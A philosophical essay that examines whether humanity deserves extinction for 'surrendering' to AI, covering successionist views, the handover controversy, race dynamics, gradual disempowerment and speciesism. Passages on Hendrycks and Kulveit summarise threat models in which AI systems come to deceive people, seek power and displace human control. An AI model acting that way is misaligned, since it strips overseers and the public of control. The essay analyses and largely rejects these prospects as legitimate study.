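Some communities nevertheless punish a whole family or clan for what one member did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, this happens where conditions are so harsh that people survive only by sticking together. A defender of the surrender argument might say that very capable machines will put all of humanity in that position, and that if everyone is liable, everyone has a reason to restrain the builders. But while a clan elder can keep an eye on his nephew, a farmer in Malawi has no way to restrain a programmer in San Francisco, however much the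 farmer has to lose.

The United Nations estimates that the world has a little over eight billion people, about a quarter of them under fifteen. There is no agreed count of the people who build the most capable AI systems, but suppose there are 8,000, or roughly one person in a million. If their machines killed everyone, about a million other people would die for every builder who died, including about 250,000 children.

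Even if we counted more people as guilty, extinction would still kill too many innocent people. If the guilty included investors, ministers, suppliers and enthusiastic customers, and numbered eight million, 999 others would die for each guilty person. If everyone aged fifteen or over were guilty, including people who have never used a computer, two billion children would still die for what their elders had done.

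The numbers change if humans die out because they stop having children. Nobody kills anyone, and the builders die of old age, as they would have anyway, so this kind of extinction hardly punishes the guilty. The hardship falls instead on the last generation, who weren't born when the builders made their decision and will grow old with no younger people to look after them.

It also seems odd to treat extinction as the penalty for risking extinction. Building a machine that might kill everyone is wrong mainly because of the deaths it might cause. If it does kill everyone, those deaths are the harm the builders caused, and most of the dead are their victims. When a drunk bus driver goes off a cliff, some people might say he got what he deserved, but they wouldn't say that about the passengers.

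### Four things the phrase could mean

People use "deserves" loosely, so someone who says that a species which surrenders deserves extinction might not be passing a verdict. They might mean that the species has lost the right to complain, or that a species like that won't last. They might also be scolding people to get them to resist.

Taken literally, the claim fails because a species isn't the sort of group that can be guilty and because the penalty would fall mostly on the innocent. It also works against the person who makes it, who presumably wants to prevent extinction. Feinberg wrote that deserving something is "always a reason" for being given it, though not always a conclusive one. So if humanity deserves extinction, that is a reason for it, and the speaker needs a weightier reason against it.

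Imagine that machines already run most of the world, and a few hundred people are planning to cut off the machines' electricity. A friend convinces them that humanity surrendered years ago and deserves extinction. They may still go ahead, because they love their families or want to live, but they now have a reason not to.

The speaker could reply that the claim is only a warning. A judge can tell a man that he will deserve prison if he steals, and this gives nobody a reason to lock him up today. This reply is fair as long as humanity hasn't surrendered. But if humanity did surrender, there would immediately be a reason for its extinction, just when people most needed to fight back.

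Another reply is that extinction would not be undeserved, but that nothing counts in its favour. Some theories of punishment similarly treat desert as a limit on what the state may do to people, never as a reason to do it. The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman objects that if someone deserves a punishment, there must be some reason to give it to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such theories would be more consistent if they replaced desert with forfeiture, the loss of a right because of what one did.

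That leads to the idea that a species which surrenders has forfeited its right to complain. This is partly true of people who knowingly took the risk. An engineer who laughed at every warning has no complaint against the people who gave them. But if the machine tries to kill him, he can still complain about it or whoever directs it, just as someone who forgets to lock her front door can still complain about the burglar. His foolishness also doesn't take away anyone else's right to complain, and most people would have a very good complaint, partly against him.

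The Darwinian version drops the moral claim and predicts that a species that makes itself replaceable will die out. This may be right if the machines can take over and have some reason to, but then the prediction depends on facts about the machines. Evolutionary history gives it little support, since no known species has built its own replacement. Extinction also doesn't show that a species did anything wrong. Dietrich points out in Philosophy Now that 99.9 percent of plant and animal species that have ever lived are already extinct. Neither the dinosaurs killed by the asteroid nor the small mammals that survived it deserved their luck.

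Finally, the phrase may be a rebuke. A football coach may tell her team at half-time that they deserve to lose because she wants them to win. This reading fits well with Feinberg's theory that what people deserve in the most basic sense is always an attitude, such as approval or disapproval, and that prizes and punishments are ways of expressing it. So people who give in needlessly might deserve strong disapproval, even though extinction would be a monstrous way to express it.

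As a rebuke, the phrase isn't logically self-defeating, but it may still defeat the speaker's purpose in practice. The coach's players know that she is on their side. Someone who reads in a stranger's post that humanity deserves extinction may reasonably conclude that the stranger despises humanity and that there is not much to save. Whether such a rebuke makes people more likely to resist is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on who is speaking. The rebuke is also too broad, since it condemns even the people who are already resisting.

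### The older charge that humanity does too much harm

People said humanity deserved to die out for the damage it does long before anyone worried about surrendering to AI. The critic Adam Kirsch describes a modern version of this view in *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, published in The Atlantic. He calls it "Anthropocene anti-humanism", after the proposed name for a geological age shaped by human activity. Its adherents think humans are bound to destroy themselves by ruining the natural world, and should welcome this as a just punishment they have brought on themselves. Kirsch contrasts them with transhumanists, who put their hopes in technology. The two groups have little in common except that both look forward to a world without *Homo sapiens*.

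The environmental charge is in some respects stronger than the charge of surrender. The damage has already happened, so nobody has to punish humanity in advance, and far more people took part in it than will ever work on AI. But Kirsch notes that much of the damage comes from people pursuing things that seem good, such as prosperity, comfort and children. A family that burns coal because it has no other way to keep warm adds to the harm but does little wrong. The people who will suffer most from climate change also include many who did the least to cause it.

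Dietrich belongs partly to both of Kirsch's groups. His 2007 argument starts from what people do to other species. He called humans themselves an extinction event, and reported that many biologists thought up to a fifth of living species could disappear within thirty years, or by about 2037. Recorded extinctions are far below this rate, but biologists have never described most species and could easily miss many losses. The argument doesn't depend on his figure, because even a much smaller loss would be terrible.

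His other complaint is how humans treat each other. He thinks natural selection explains much of the worst human behaviour, including rape and the abuse of children by stepfathers, so he doubts that moral education can do much about it. He would therefore rather leave the planet to machines, which he would build with only the good parts of human nature.

If Dietrich is right about the causes, though, it is harder to say that humanity deserves anything, because people are less to blame for evolved tendencies than for what they freely choose. He could answer that his argument doesn't depend on what humans deserve, since he is comparing a world of humans with a world of kind machines and thinks the machines' world would be better. That position is consistent, but it isn't a claim that humans deserve extinction. An inherited tendency also doesn't make someone guilty. Most stepfathers never harm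 a child, and it would be unjust to punish them because abuse is more common among stepfathers.

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), from which Kirsch quotes, the South African philosopher David Benatar looked forward to a time when there will be no people and things will be as they should be. But the book mostly argues that coming into existence harms the person who comes into existence. That argument doesn't imply that humanity deserves extinction, because it treats people as victims of what happened to them.

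Benatar later added what he calls a misanthropic argument, which is closer to an accusation. He argues that people have a presumptive duty, meaning one that strong enough reasons could outweigh, not to create new members of any species that causes vast amounts of suffering and death. Because he thinks humans are such a species, he concludes that people have a presumptive duty not to have children. The argument doesn't require anyone to be guilty, just as one could argue against breeding a dangerous kind of dog without blaming the dogs. It also doesn't permit killing people who already exist.

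In a 2018 essay for the New York Times, the American philosopher Todd May asked whether human extinction would be a tragedy. He thought it would be, because art, science and reason would disappear with humans. But he also thought it might make the world better, because humans cause so much suffering to other animals. May was tentative about this, and he thought it would be too much to ask people now alive to end their lives. Like Benatar, he was weighing harms and benefits, and an outcome can be better on balance without anyone deserving it. For example, a village might be better off if a bad-tempered old man died, but he doesn't deserve to die for that reason.

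Of these views, only the anti-humanism that Kirsch describes treats extinction as a just punishment, and it faces the same objection as before. Even if most people do harm, that doesn't make everyone guilty. For example, neither an eighteenth-century Inuit hunter nor a newborn baby today has wrecked the climate.

People can also stop the harm without going extinct. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* (1962) exposed the dangers of the pesticide DDT, wanted people to control insects with methods that wouldn't destroy people too. She didn't ask them to give up pesticides altogether. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and the bald eagle, which DDT had helped bring close to extinction in most of the country, came off the American list of endangered species in 2007, the year Dietrich published his essay. Murder rates in western Europe are also far lower than in the Middle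 Ages, although human genes have hardly changed since. Dietrich says that anyone who believes in education is welcome to try it. People have tried it, along with laws and police forces, and the results are mixed but much better than nothing.

Anti-humanists often answer that reform is too little and too late. They may be right about some kinds of damage, but that wouldn't show that humanity should die out. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review in The New Atlantis of Kirsch's book on the subject, observes that people don't think an individual's mortality justifies suicide or homicide. Similarly, even if humanity will end at some point, that seems to be no reason to end it now. People can still do plenty of useful things, as a doctor can for a patient who can't be cured.

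The environmental charge also conflicts with the surrender argument. Surrendering something is shameful only if it was worth keeping. If humanity is so destructive that it ought to disappear, it did nothing wrong by failing to defend itself, and building its replacement might be the most decent thing it ever did.

### Blame for choosing on behalf of others

A narrower claim is defensible: people who choose replacement on behalf of others, without their consent and without necessity, can deserve blame for it. They are capable of acting, and the blame is for something they did. If they also knew about the danger and could have refused, they were responsible for the choice. Organised groups such as companies and governments can meet these conditions too, so it makes sense to blame them. But French warns that blame for a company doesn't automatically pass to each employee, so one has to ask what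 each of them did.

The philosopher Gregory Mellema lists several ways of being complicit in a wrong, including ordering it, advising it, consenting to it, praising it and failing to stop it. A chief executive who orders the release of a system that nobody can control is much more to blame than an essayist who praises the decision, and the essayist is more to blame than a customer who never thought about it. Penalties can differ accordingly. The essayist might face public criticism, while the executive might face dismissal, or even prison if the law provides for it.

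This blame doesn't depend on whether anyone dies. A man who drives home drunk and hits nobody has been lucky, but he is still to blame for driving drunk. Likewise, if a company takes a serious risk with everyone's lives and the machine turns out to be harmless, the people who made the decision still deserve blame. A man who has his own mind uploaded, knowing that the procedure may kill him, is in a different position because he risks only his own life, though his family may be heartbroken if he dies.

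## Who accepts replacement, and whether they could refuse

A person surrenders only by accepting a loss they could have refused. The charge of surrender is therefore strongest against people who accept replacement and could help prevent it, and it isn't obvious how many there are. A retired professor may look forward to AI taking over but have no influence on whether it does, while the head of an AI company may have a good deal of influence but hate the prospect.

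### People who welcome it

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and wrote about it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The audience loudly applauded Faggella's talk. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella called Carson brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

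Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, though only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on because developers had trained AI on human writing. Roman writing has survived too, but that would have been little comfort to Romans who were about to be killed.

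Samuel says this isn't a fringe view. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the symposium, as did people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. But some who attended, including Carson and Samuel herself, didn't hold the view. Samuel had also promised to name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't tell how senior the other attendees were.

David Price made a more cautious estimate in a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. He describes "cheerful apocalyptics", people in AI who don't mind if it eventually pushes humanity aside, and considers theirs a niche position with some influential believers. These include Google's co-founder Larry Page and Richard Sutton, who thinks succession by AI is inevitable. Sutton told him it would be OK for AIs to wipe out humanity if humans really were holding the universe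 back from being the best it could be. That condition is demanding, and someone could agree with Sutton's sentence and still oppose every AI project under way.

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told Price that AI researchers often say over dinner that people should get out of AI's way. He thinks few people believe this, but that those who do hold very influential positions. His estimate is only an impression, and people can be influential in different ways. Sutton is a revered scientist but, as Futurism points out, doesn't make decisions at a big technology company. Page no longer runs Google's parent company but is still one of its controlling shareholders.

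Yoshua Bengio, who like Sutton has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has replied that such projects should be criminal. A law could forbid people to build a machine meant to replace everyone. But it could hardly forbid the researcher at the drinks party to feel cheerful about extinction, and his feelings may not affect the code he writes. It would make more sense to base the law on what a machine can do and what precautions its makers have taken, whatever they hope will happen.

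Other statements are harder to interpret. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that superintelligence should replace humans. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. But a bootloader stays on the computer after it has run, so the metaphor doesn't settle whether humans would survive. Musk has also said he founded his brain-chip company, Neuralink, to help humanity merge with AI.

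*“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that the word "successionism" makes acceptance of replacement look rarer than it is. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI alone but want transformed versions of themselves, such as uploaded minds, to replace the present species. Counting them would make the group that accepts replacement much larger. But "surrender" describes them badly, because they expect to be among the replacements, and if they have wronged anyone, it is the people they would leave behind.

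### Handing over control

Accepting a loss of control seems to be more common than accepting extinction, but two writers give conflicting impressions and neither has data. Ruxandra Teslo, a writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, reports in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that many people she met there hope for a "handover", in which humans live comfortably while a benevolent AI decides where civilisation goes. She thinks successionism is less popular. *Why I am not a successionist*, a post on LessWrong, suggests instead that a large fraction of people who work on AI safety would endorse replacement by a sufficiently advanced and well-behaved AI.

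One man who builds AI at a large company told Teslo that he didn't want a handover, but that nobody could stop superintelligence any more and a handover was better than everyone dying. This is an odd view for someone building AI, since he could at least stop working on it himself. But his leaving might achieve nothing, because his employer could hire somebody else.

The subject became a public dispute in November 2026. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. According to the summary in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, these sources were describing some employees associated with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mills also cited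 an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Amodei called it absurd to attribute this view to him. He wrote that people have defended autocracy for millennia by claiming it makes better decisions than democracy, and that even if this were true, it wouldn't justify giving up legitimacy and self-determination. He thinks the same objection applies to government by AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared this response with Amodei's earlier public statements and found them consistent.

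The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* recalls two remarks that help explain the suspicion. In late 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would give humans orders, and in February 2026 he said that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But the first remark is a forecast, and the second concerns particular tasks. Amodei distinguishes between AI running the world and AI driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the AI industry finds it increasingly hard to keep these apart. For example, if software sets a mayor's budget, assigns the police patrols and drafts her speeches, she still holds office, but it's unclear whether she is still running the city.

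Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, have also spoken against giving up control. So the people who accept replacement most openly mostly don't run AI companies, and several people who do run them deny accepting it. Mowshowitz doubts that the denials mean much. He knows of no alternative to a handover that isn't at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, an executive who rejects a handover while racing to build superintelligence is working toward either a handover or something at least as bad.

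### What the public thinks

Samuel writes that most people are definitely not okay with being replaced. She is very probably right, but the evidence is indirect, because there doesn't seem to be a large survey on whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humans.

The closest thing to a poll on replacement is a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against unsafe AI, ran in autumn 2025. About 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. Some of the 64 percent would be happy with a superintelligence that obeyed humans and others never want one, but neither group would accept a machine that took control from humans.

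The institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The list shows that opposition crosses political lines, but not how common it is, because it doesn't count people who disagreed.

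Most Americans also want more control over how AI is used in their lives. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024, 55 percent of the public and 57 percent of the experts said they did.

In the largest survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked mostly about likelihood. They surveyed 2,778 people in 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 5 percent. This doesn't show how many respondents would mind. They also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, but gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome, so a respondent who thought extinction could be a fine result had no natural way to say so.

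Some weaker evidence comes from politics. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's competitors privately worry that talk of ceding control will worsen the political backlash against AI, which suggests they don't expect voters to welcome the idea.

### A race that neither developer wants

Replacement may be hard to prevent even though so few people accept it, because developers can each prefer that nobody builds a dangerous machine and still build one. Suppose companies A and B could each build a machine able to take control from humans. In each cell of the table, the first number is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

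| | B restrains itself | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company would most like to be the only one with the machine, and would least like its rival to be the only one. If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

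Neither company accepted the result, and neither could have prevented it alone. They could have prevented it together if each had been able to check on the other. Suppose a treaty lets inspectors detect whether a company builds and imposes a penalty of 2 if it does. A company that builds alone then gets 2, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. A company that builds alongside its rival gets −1, less than the 0 it would get by holding back. Each company therefore does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Any penalty greater than 1 has this effect.

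The table leaves out the chance that the machine kills its owners too. Suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −10 to both companies. Otherwise, they get the payoffs above. Building alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 on average.

| | B restrains itself | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | −1, 2.6 |
| A builds | 2.6, −1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

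Now A prefers to hold back if it trusts B to do the same, because 3 is more than 2.6. If A expects B to build, it still builds, because −0.1 is better than −1. Joint restraint is now stable, but only if each side trusts the other to hold back.

It also depends on both companies believing in the danger. If B thinks the chance of disaster is only 1 percent, it values building alone at about 3.9 and builds. A still puts the chance at 10 percent, but it expects B to build, so it builds too. But if A thinks a second machine would raise the chance of disaster to 20 percent, building alongside B is worth −1.2 to A, and A should hold back even if B builds.

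Real developers can do more than decide once whether to build. They can slow down, watch each other, and respond next month to what a rival did this month. Repeated rounds like these often make cooperation easier, but not if the first company to succeed can prevent the next one. There are also more than two developers, which makes it more likely that at least one is an optimist.

Teslo, quoted by Mowshowitz, has noticed that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. This is roughly what the first table predicts. Their position partly excuses them for building AI, but not for opposing the inspectors. A company that says it is trapped in a race, but lobbies against rules that would end the race for everyone, is opposing the only kind of refusal available to it.

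### Losing influence without a decision

The two companies decide to build something, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how humans could lose control without anyone choosing that outcome. The paper starts by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers pay wages because they need workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they can't ignore all of them for long.

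When AI does the same work more cheaply, competition pushes firms to automate even if their owners regret it. Workers earn a smaller share of all income, and businesses cater more to whoever still has money to spend. Governments then start to get most of their revenue from AI companies and to replace clerks, police and soldiers with software. They have less to fear from their citizens as a result, much as rulers with oil wells often have less to fear than rulers who depend on taxes. Meanwhile AI writes more of what people read and keeps more of them company, so an idea can spread widely even if it does people no good.

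These changes reinforce each other. Rich automated firms lobby for laws that favour automation, and those laws make them richer. Citizens would normally use politics to correct the economy, but politicians need them less than before. Without any machine rebelling, people might eventually be unable to change course, or even to afford land and energy that machines can use more profitably.

One objection is that people keep their votes and property when they stop being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies fear losing their votes. This is a good reason to doubt that people lose their influence along with their jobs. But the judges, officials and police officers who enforce pensioners' rights are human and have parents of their own. Pensioners could be less sure of that enforcement if machines held all those posts and a few firms owned the machines.

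Another objection is that AI systems which did what their users wanted would warn people and help them keep their influence. That would help a great deal with problems caused by people not understanding what is happening, but less with competition. For example, a shopkeeper's loyal AI adviser might correctly tell her that she has to dismiss her staff or close the shop.

The early steps of the mechanism seem plausible, since firms already automate for these reasons. The later steps are more speculative, because they require nearly every government to fail in similar ways. A country that taxed AI heavily and shared the proceeds could remain democratic for a long time, unless rivals that didn't do this became much stronger.

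Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a more general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their features, and differ in how well they spread. AI systems come in many versions, developers base new ones on old ones, and people copy the successful ones more. So Hendrycks thinks that selection will shape AI as it shaped animals, and that competition between companies and between armies will favour systems that can operate without humans. Suppose one accounting program asks for approval before every payment and another pays without asking. Most firms will buy the second if it rarely makes mistakes, and the makers of the first will either copy it or go out of business. Hendrycks fears that the same pressure will eventually favour systems that deceive people and seek power.

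A similar pressure may act on the developers. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who claims that betting on powerful AI has for decades been the best predictor of an organisation's success, and that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals.

One reply to Hendrycks is that AI developers are more like dog breeders than like nature. Breeders turned wolves into animals that are mostly fond of people, and customers who want honest, obedient software will encourage companies to make it. But breeders can select only for what they notice. They selected for flat faces and produced pugs that struggle to breathe. If customers can't tell an honest program from one that only seems honest, they will reward programs for seeming honest.

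The more important weakness is that the argument doesn't establish what selection will favour, which depends on the rules. If the law required human approval for large payments, the program that never asks would lose its advantage, and firms that kept asking would stay in business. Hendrycks himself recommends safety rules and cooperation between developers for this reason. His argument suggests that replacement will happen unless people organise to prevent it, but it doesn't show that they can't.

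### Why the idea appeals to builders

Kulveit has also tried to explain why some people welcome replacement. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he argues that beliefs can spread from person to person because they relieve discomfort, whether or not they are true. He says most people who make AI more capable have heard the argument that it could end badly for everyone, but also want to think of themselves as good. They may grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe, want to be on the winning side, and have grown up believing that technological progress is good.

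A builder can relieve this tension by deciding that the risk is low, or that it's better for responsible people like him to get there first. Successionism is a rarer but very thorough solution. It sees the builder as a hero on the right side of history and says the future will be good even if the worst happens. Kulveit expects the pull to be strongest among people closest to the work.

He says he isn't examining whether successionism is true, and his account can't show it is false, because people can hold a true belief for comforting reasons. Many parents believe, partly because they couldn't bear the alternative, that their children love them, and most of them are right. His method can also be applied to beliefs on every side of the debate. One reader of the post wondered whether near-certain doom might be a comfortable belief too, because bad news no longer hurts and nobody's personal failure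 makes the difference. Another thought most successionists had never felt the fear or sadness that the belief supposedly cures.

Kulveit supports his account with quotations, not measurements, but it could be tested. If he is right, successionism should be more common among people who build AI than among equally well-informed people who don't. One successionist replied that he doesn't work in AI himself, but a single case is weak evidence.

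Even without a test, his account gives people a reason to discount some testimony. If builders would find an idea attractive whether or not it was true, their approval is poor evidence for it, and their arguments have to be judged on their merits. The same applies to the claim that nobody can stop superintelligence, which is a very comforting belief for anyone helping to build it.

### What would count as consent

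Kulveit objects to successionism partly on grounds of legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, he says, so anyone who wants AI to inherit it instead would mainly have to rely on force or trickery. That conclusion is hasty, because people might change their minds for good reasons. But they would have to be asked in a way that made their answer count. When a patient consents to an operation, the surgeon has explained the risks, the patient can say no, and it is the patient's own body. Collective consent to replacement would similarly require information, a real alternative, and a voice for everyone affected.

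Using a chatbot doesn't amount to consenting to replacement, just as filling a car with petrol doesn't amount to consenting to a hotter planet. Voters asked for their consent would need to know which kind of replacement was on offer, since agreeing to one kind isn't agreeing to another. They would also need to know that experts disagree about whether humans could keep control, and they might reasonably answer that they want to wait until somebody knows.

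A real alternative is harder to provide. Suppose one country held an honest referendum on building superintelligence while its rival was certain to go ahead. Many people would vote yes because their rival was building it anyway, just as a man hands over his wallet at knifepoint. The vote would show only what people prefer when refusal is pointless. The main developers would therefore have to reach an enforceable agreement before any vote could be meaningful.

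AI companies have so far consulted people only about details. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude's behaviour. Garrison Lovely, in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), complains that in such exercises companies let people adjust the machine but never ask them whether it should exist, then decide for themselves what to do with the answers. Amodei has said that some combination of democratic governments should perhaps oversee the technology. Lovely answers that a democratic process would have started with the decision to build it.

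Consent matters more when a mistake is grave and hard to undo, and Lovely's demand seems reasonable for a machine that might permanently take control from humans. Nobody held a vote on electricity or the internet, though, and a society would invent very little if it required a vote on every invention.

How much agreement is enough also depends on what people would lose. A majority can choose a government that the minority dislikes, partly because everyone can vote it out later. A majority might also be entitled to put a machine in charge of some public services, if voters could later remove it. But a majority couldn't consent on the minority's behalf to a government that nobody could remove, still less to everyone's death. Each adult can decide not to have children without anyone's vote, but children already alive can't consent to being the last generation, and they would live with the result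 longest.

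## Loyalty to one's own species and the charge of speciesism

According to the surrender argument, people who don't side with humans deserve blame. This assumes that humans must take their own side, not just that they may. Larry Page apparently thinks they shouldn't. In the best-known quarrel on the subject, he called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

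Accounts differ on when Larry Page and Elon Musk quarreled. Business Insider's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species* (2023) follows the New York Times in placing the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, where Page reportedly said that humans would eventually merge with machines. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson places it at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fortune (2023). The two men may have had the argument more than once. In Isaacson's version, which Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* also relates, Musk warned that AI might replace humans unless people put safeguards in place. Page asked why a conscious machine would be worth less than a conscious human. Musk replied that he was pro-human and liked humanity.

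The insult is fairly well documented. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, reported it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and Musk repeated it under oath in 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. A more damaging detail seems to come from Musk alone. In testimony quoted in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as the AI survived. In Tegmark's account, Page's view is milder: he expects things to go well if people let digital minds be free.

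Musk had a motive to make Page sound alarming, because he was telling the court that he had helped found OpenAI as the opposite of Google. The jury rejected his lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about what OpenAI had become, so the verdict doesn't show whether the jurors believed him about Page. Page doesn't seem to have told his side in public.

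Page's question was a good one, whatever his exact words were, and Musk's reply, "I like humanity," sounds more like a refusal to answer than an answer. Some philosophers think it does answer the question, and that Musk may not have needed to say more.

### What the charge of speciesism establishes

The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" in his book *Animal Liberation* (1975). In an interview quoted in Jacobin's *Peter Singer’s Race Problem* (2015), he says that humans show speciesism when they give animals' interests less weight than the similar interests of humans. A pig has no similar interest in voting, so denying it a vote does not wrong it. But if a burn hurts a pig as much as it would hurt a child, Singer thinks the pig's pain counts just as much.

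The same reasoning extends to machines that have interests. A chess program has no interest in winning, but if someone built a program that could suffer, its suffering would count as much as similar suffering in a human. A company that tormented such programs for entertainment couldn't defend itself by pointing out that they weren't human. Someone who rejects this is a speciesist in Singer's sense, and it is hard to see what could justify that view.

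But counting machines' interests equally with ours doesn't mean that humans must step aside. Suppose a tenant and a stranger would benefit equally from living in the tenant's flat. Counting their interests equally gives the tenant no reason to move out. A successionist needs a further premise, for example that the machines would be much happier than humans or that there would be many more of them. Such a premise is a claim about comparative welfare, and accusing humans of speciesism doesn't establish it.

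People who decline to build a machine aren't disregarding its interests, since a machine that never exists has none. Someone who decides not to get a dog isn't being cruel to animals. The charge of speciesism is therefore much more useful against people who would mistreat conscious machines than against people who would rather not make them.

### Williams on the human point of view

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher who died in 2003, went further. He thought people need no deeper reason to care about human beings than that they are human. Williams's *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death, begins with the idea that humans matter to the universe. Renaissance writers such as Petrarch celebrated human excellence. Martin Luther thought humans were wretched sinners, but that their wretchedness was of the greatest concern to God. Other people, impressed by the size of the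 universe, conclude that humans hardly matter.

Williams thinks the last group makes the same mistake as the others. They suppose that human activities have failed a test of cosmic importance, but there is no such test. If the universe has no point of view, it can't rank humans either low or high. Human activities are important or unimportant only from somebody's point of view, and so far the only point of view available is the human one. People who favour human beings may simply be expressing the fact that humans are more important to them, without claiming that humans are more important in absolute terms.

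Critics reply that a preference without a reason is a prejudice. Williams answers that "it's a human being" is itself a reason. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help for that reason alone, without first asking how intelligent the victims are.

Singer would replace this reason with a list of properties that make a being a person, such as self-awareness and rationality, and would check each individual against the list. Williams asks why these properties should count when being human doesn't. If they count because people value them, people value being human too. If they count because the universe is simply better for containing them, the argument again relies on the idea of cosmic importance.

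Singer answers that what matters is, roughly, the welfare of everyone affected. Utilitarians like him, who judge actions by their effects on welfare, sometimes explain this with an imaginary observer who knows about everyone's experiences and favours nobody. Williams doubts that they have thought about what it would be like to be such an observer. He argues that anyone who felt all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet to stop it.

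Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu both think Williams's argument overlooks happiness. They say the observer would also take on every pleasure, and only an extreme pessimist would assume that the suffering outweighed it. Grau defends Williams by suggesting that no sane being could bear the suffering, even alongside the pleasures. But this does little to undermine utilitarianism. A hospital administrator might break down if she felt every patient's pain, but she can still decide fairly which ward needs more nurses.

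The failure of this example does not refute Williams's more general point. Singer starts from the badness of suffering and Williams from the importance of human beings, and neither can appeal to the universe to show that the other's starting point is wrong. Savulescu replies that people have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, not just because they disapprove of it. He may be right, but as Grau points out, if there are reasons that don't depend on what people approve of, there might also be one for humans to care about humanity.

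### Aliens who conclude that humans should go

At the end of the essay, Williams imagines that intelligent aliens arrive on Earth. If they want to kill everyone, as in the film *Independence Day*, he thinks the case is ethically easy, and people will defend themselves. He finds the cases harder when the aliens are nicer.

In "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams imagines aliens coming to Earth. He first supposes that they are kind and helpful but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and that they want to live very close to humans. He then supposes that they look quite pleasant, are benevolent and reasonable, and have had much more success than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and of whatever cultural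 peculiarities get in the way.

Humans would probably disagree about this. Williams calls those who would go along with the aliens collaborators and the others resisters. The collaborators appeal to principles that any rational being could accept. The resisters say "Stand up for human beings", which Williams thinks is also an ethical appeal, to loyalty to one's species. People already rely on this loyalty whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They rarely have to say so because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

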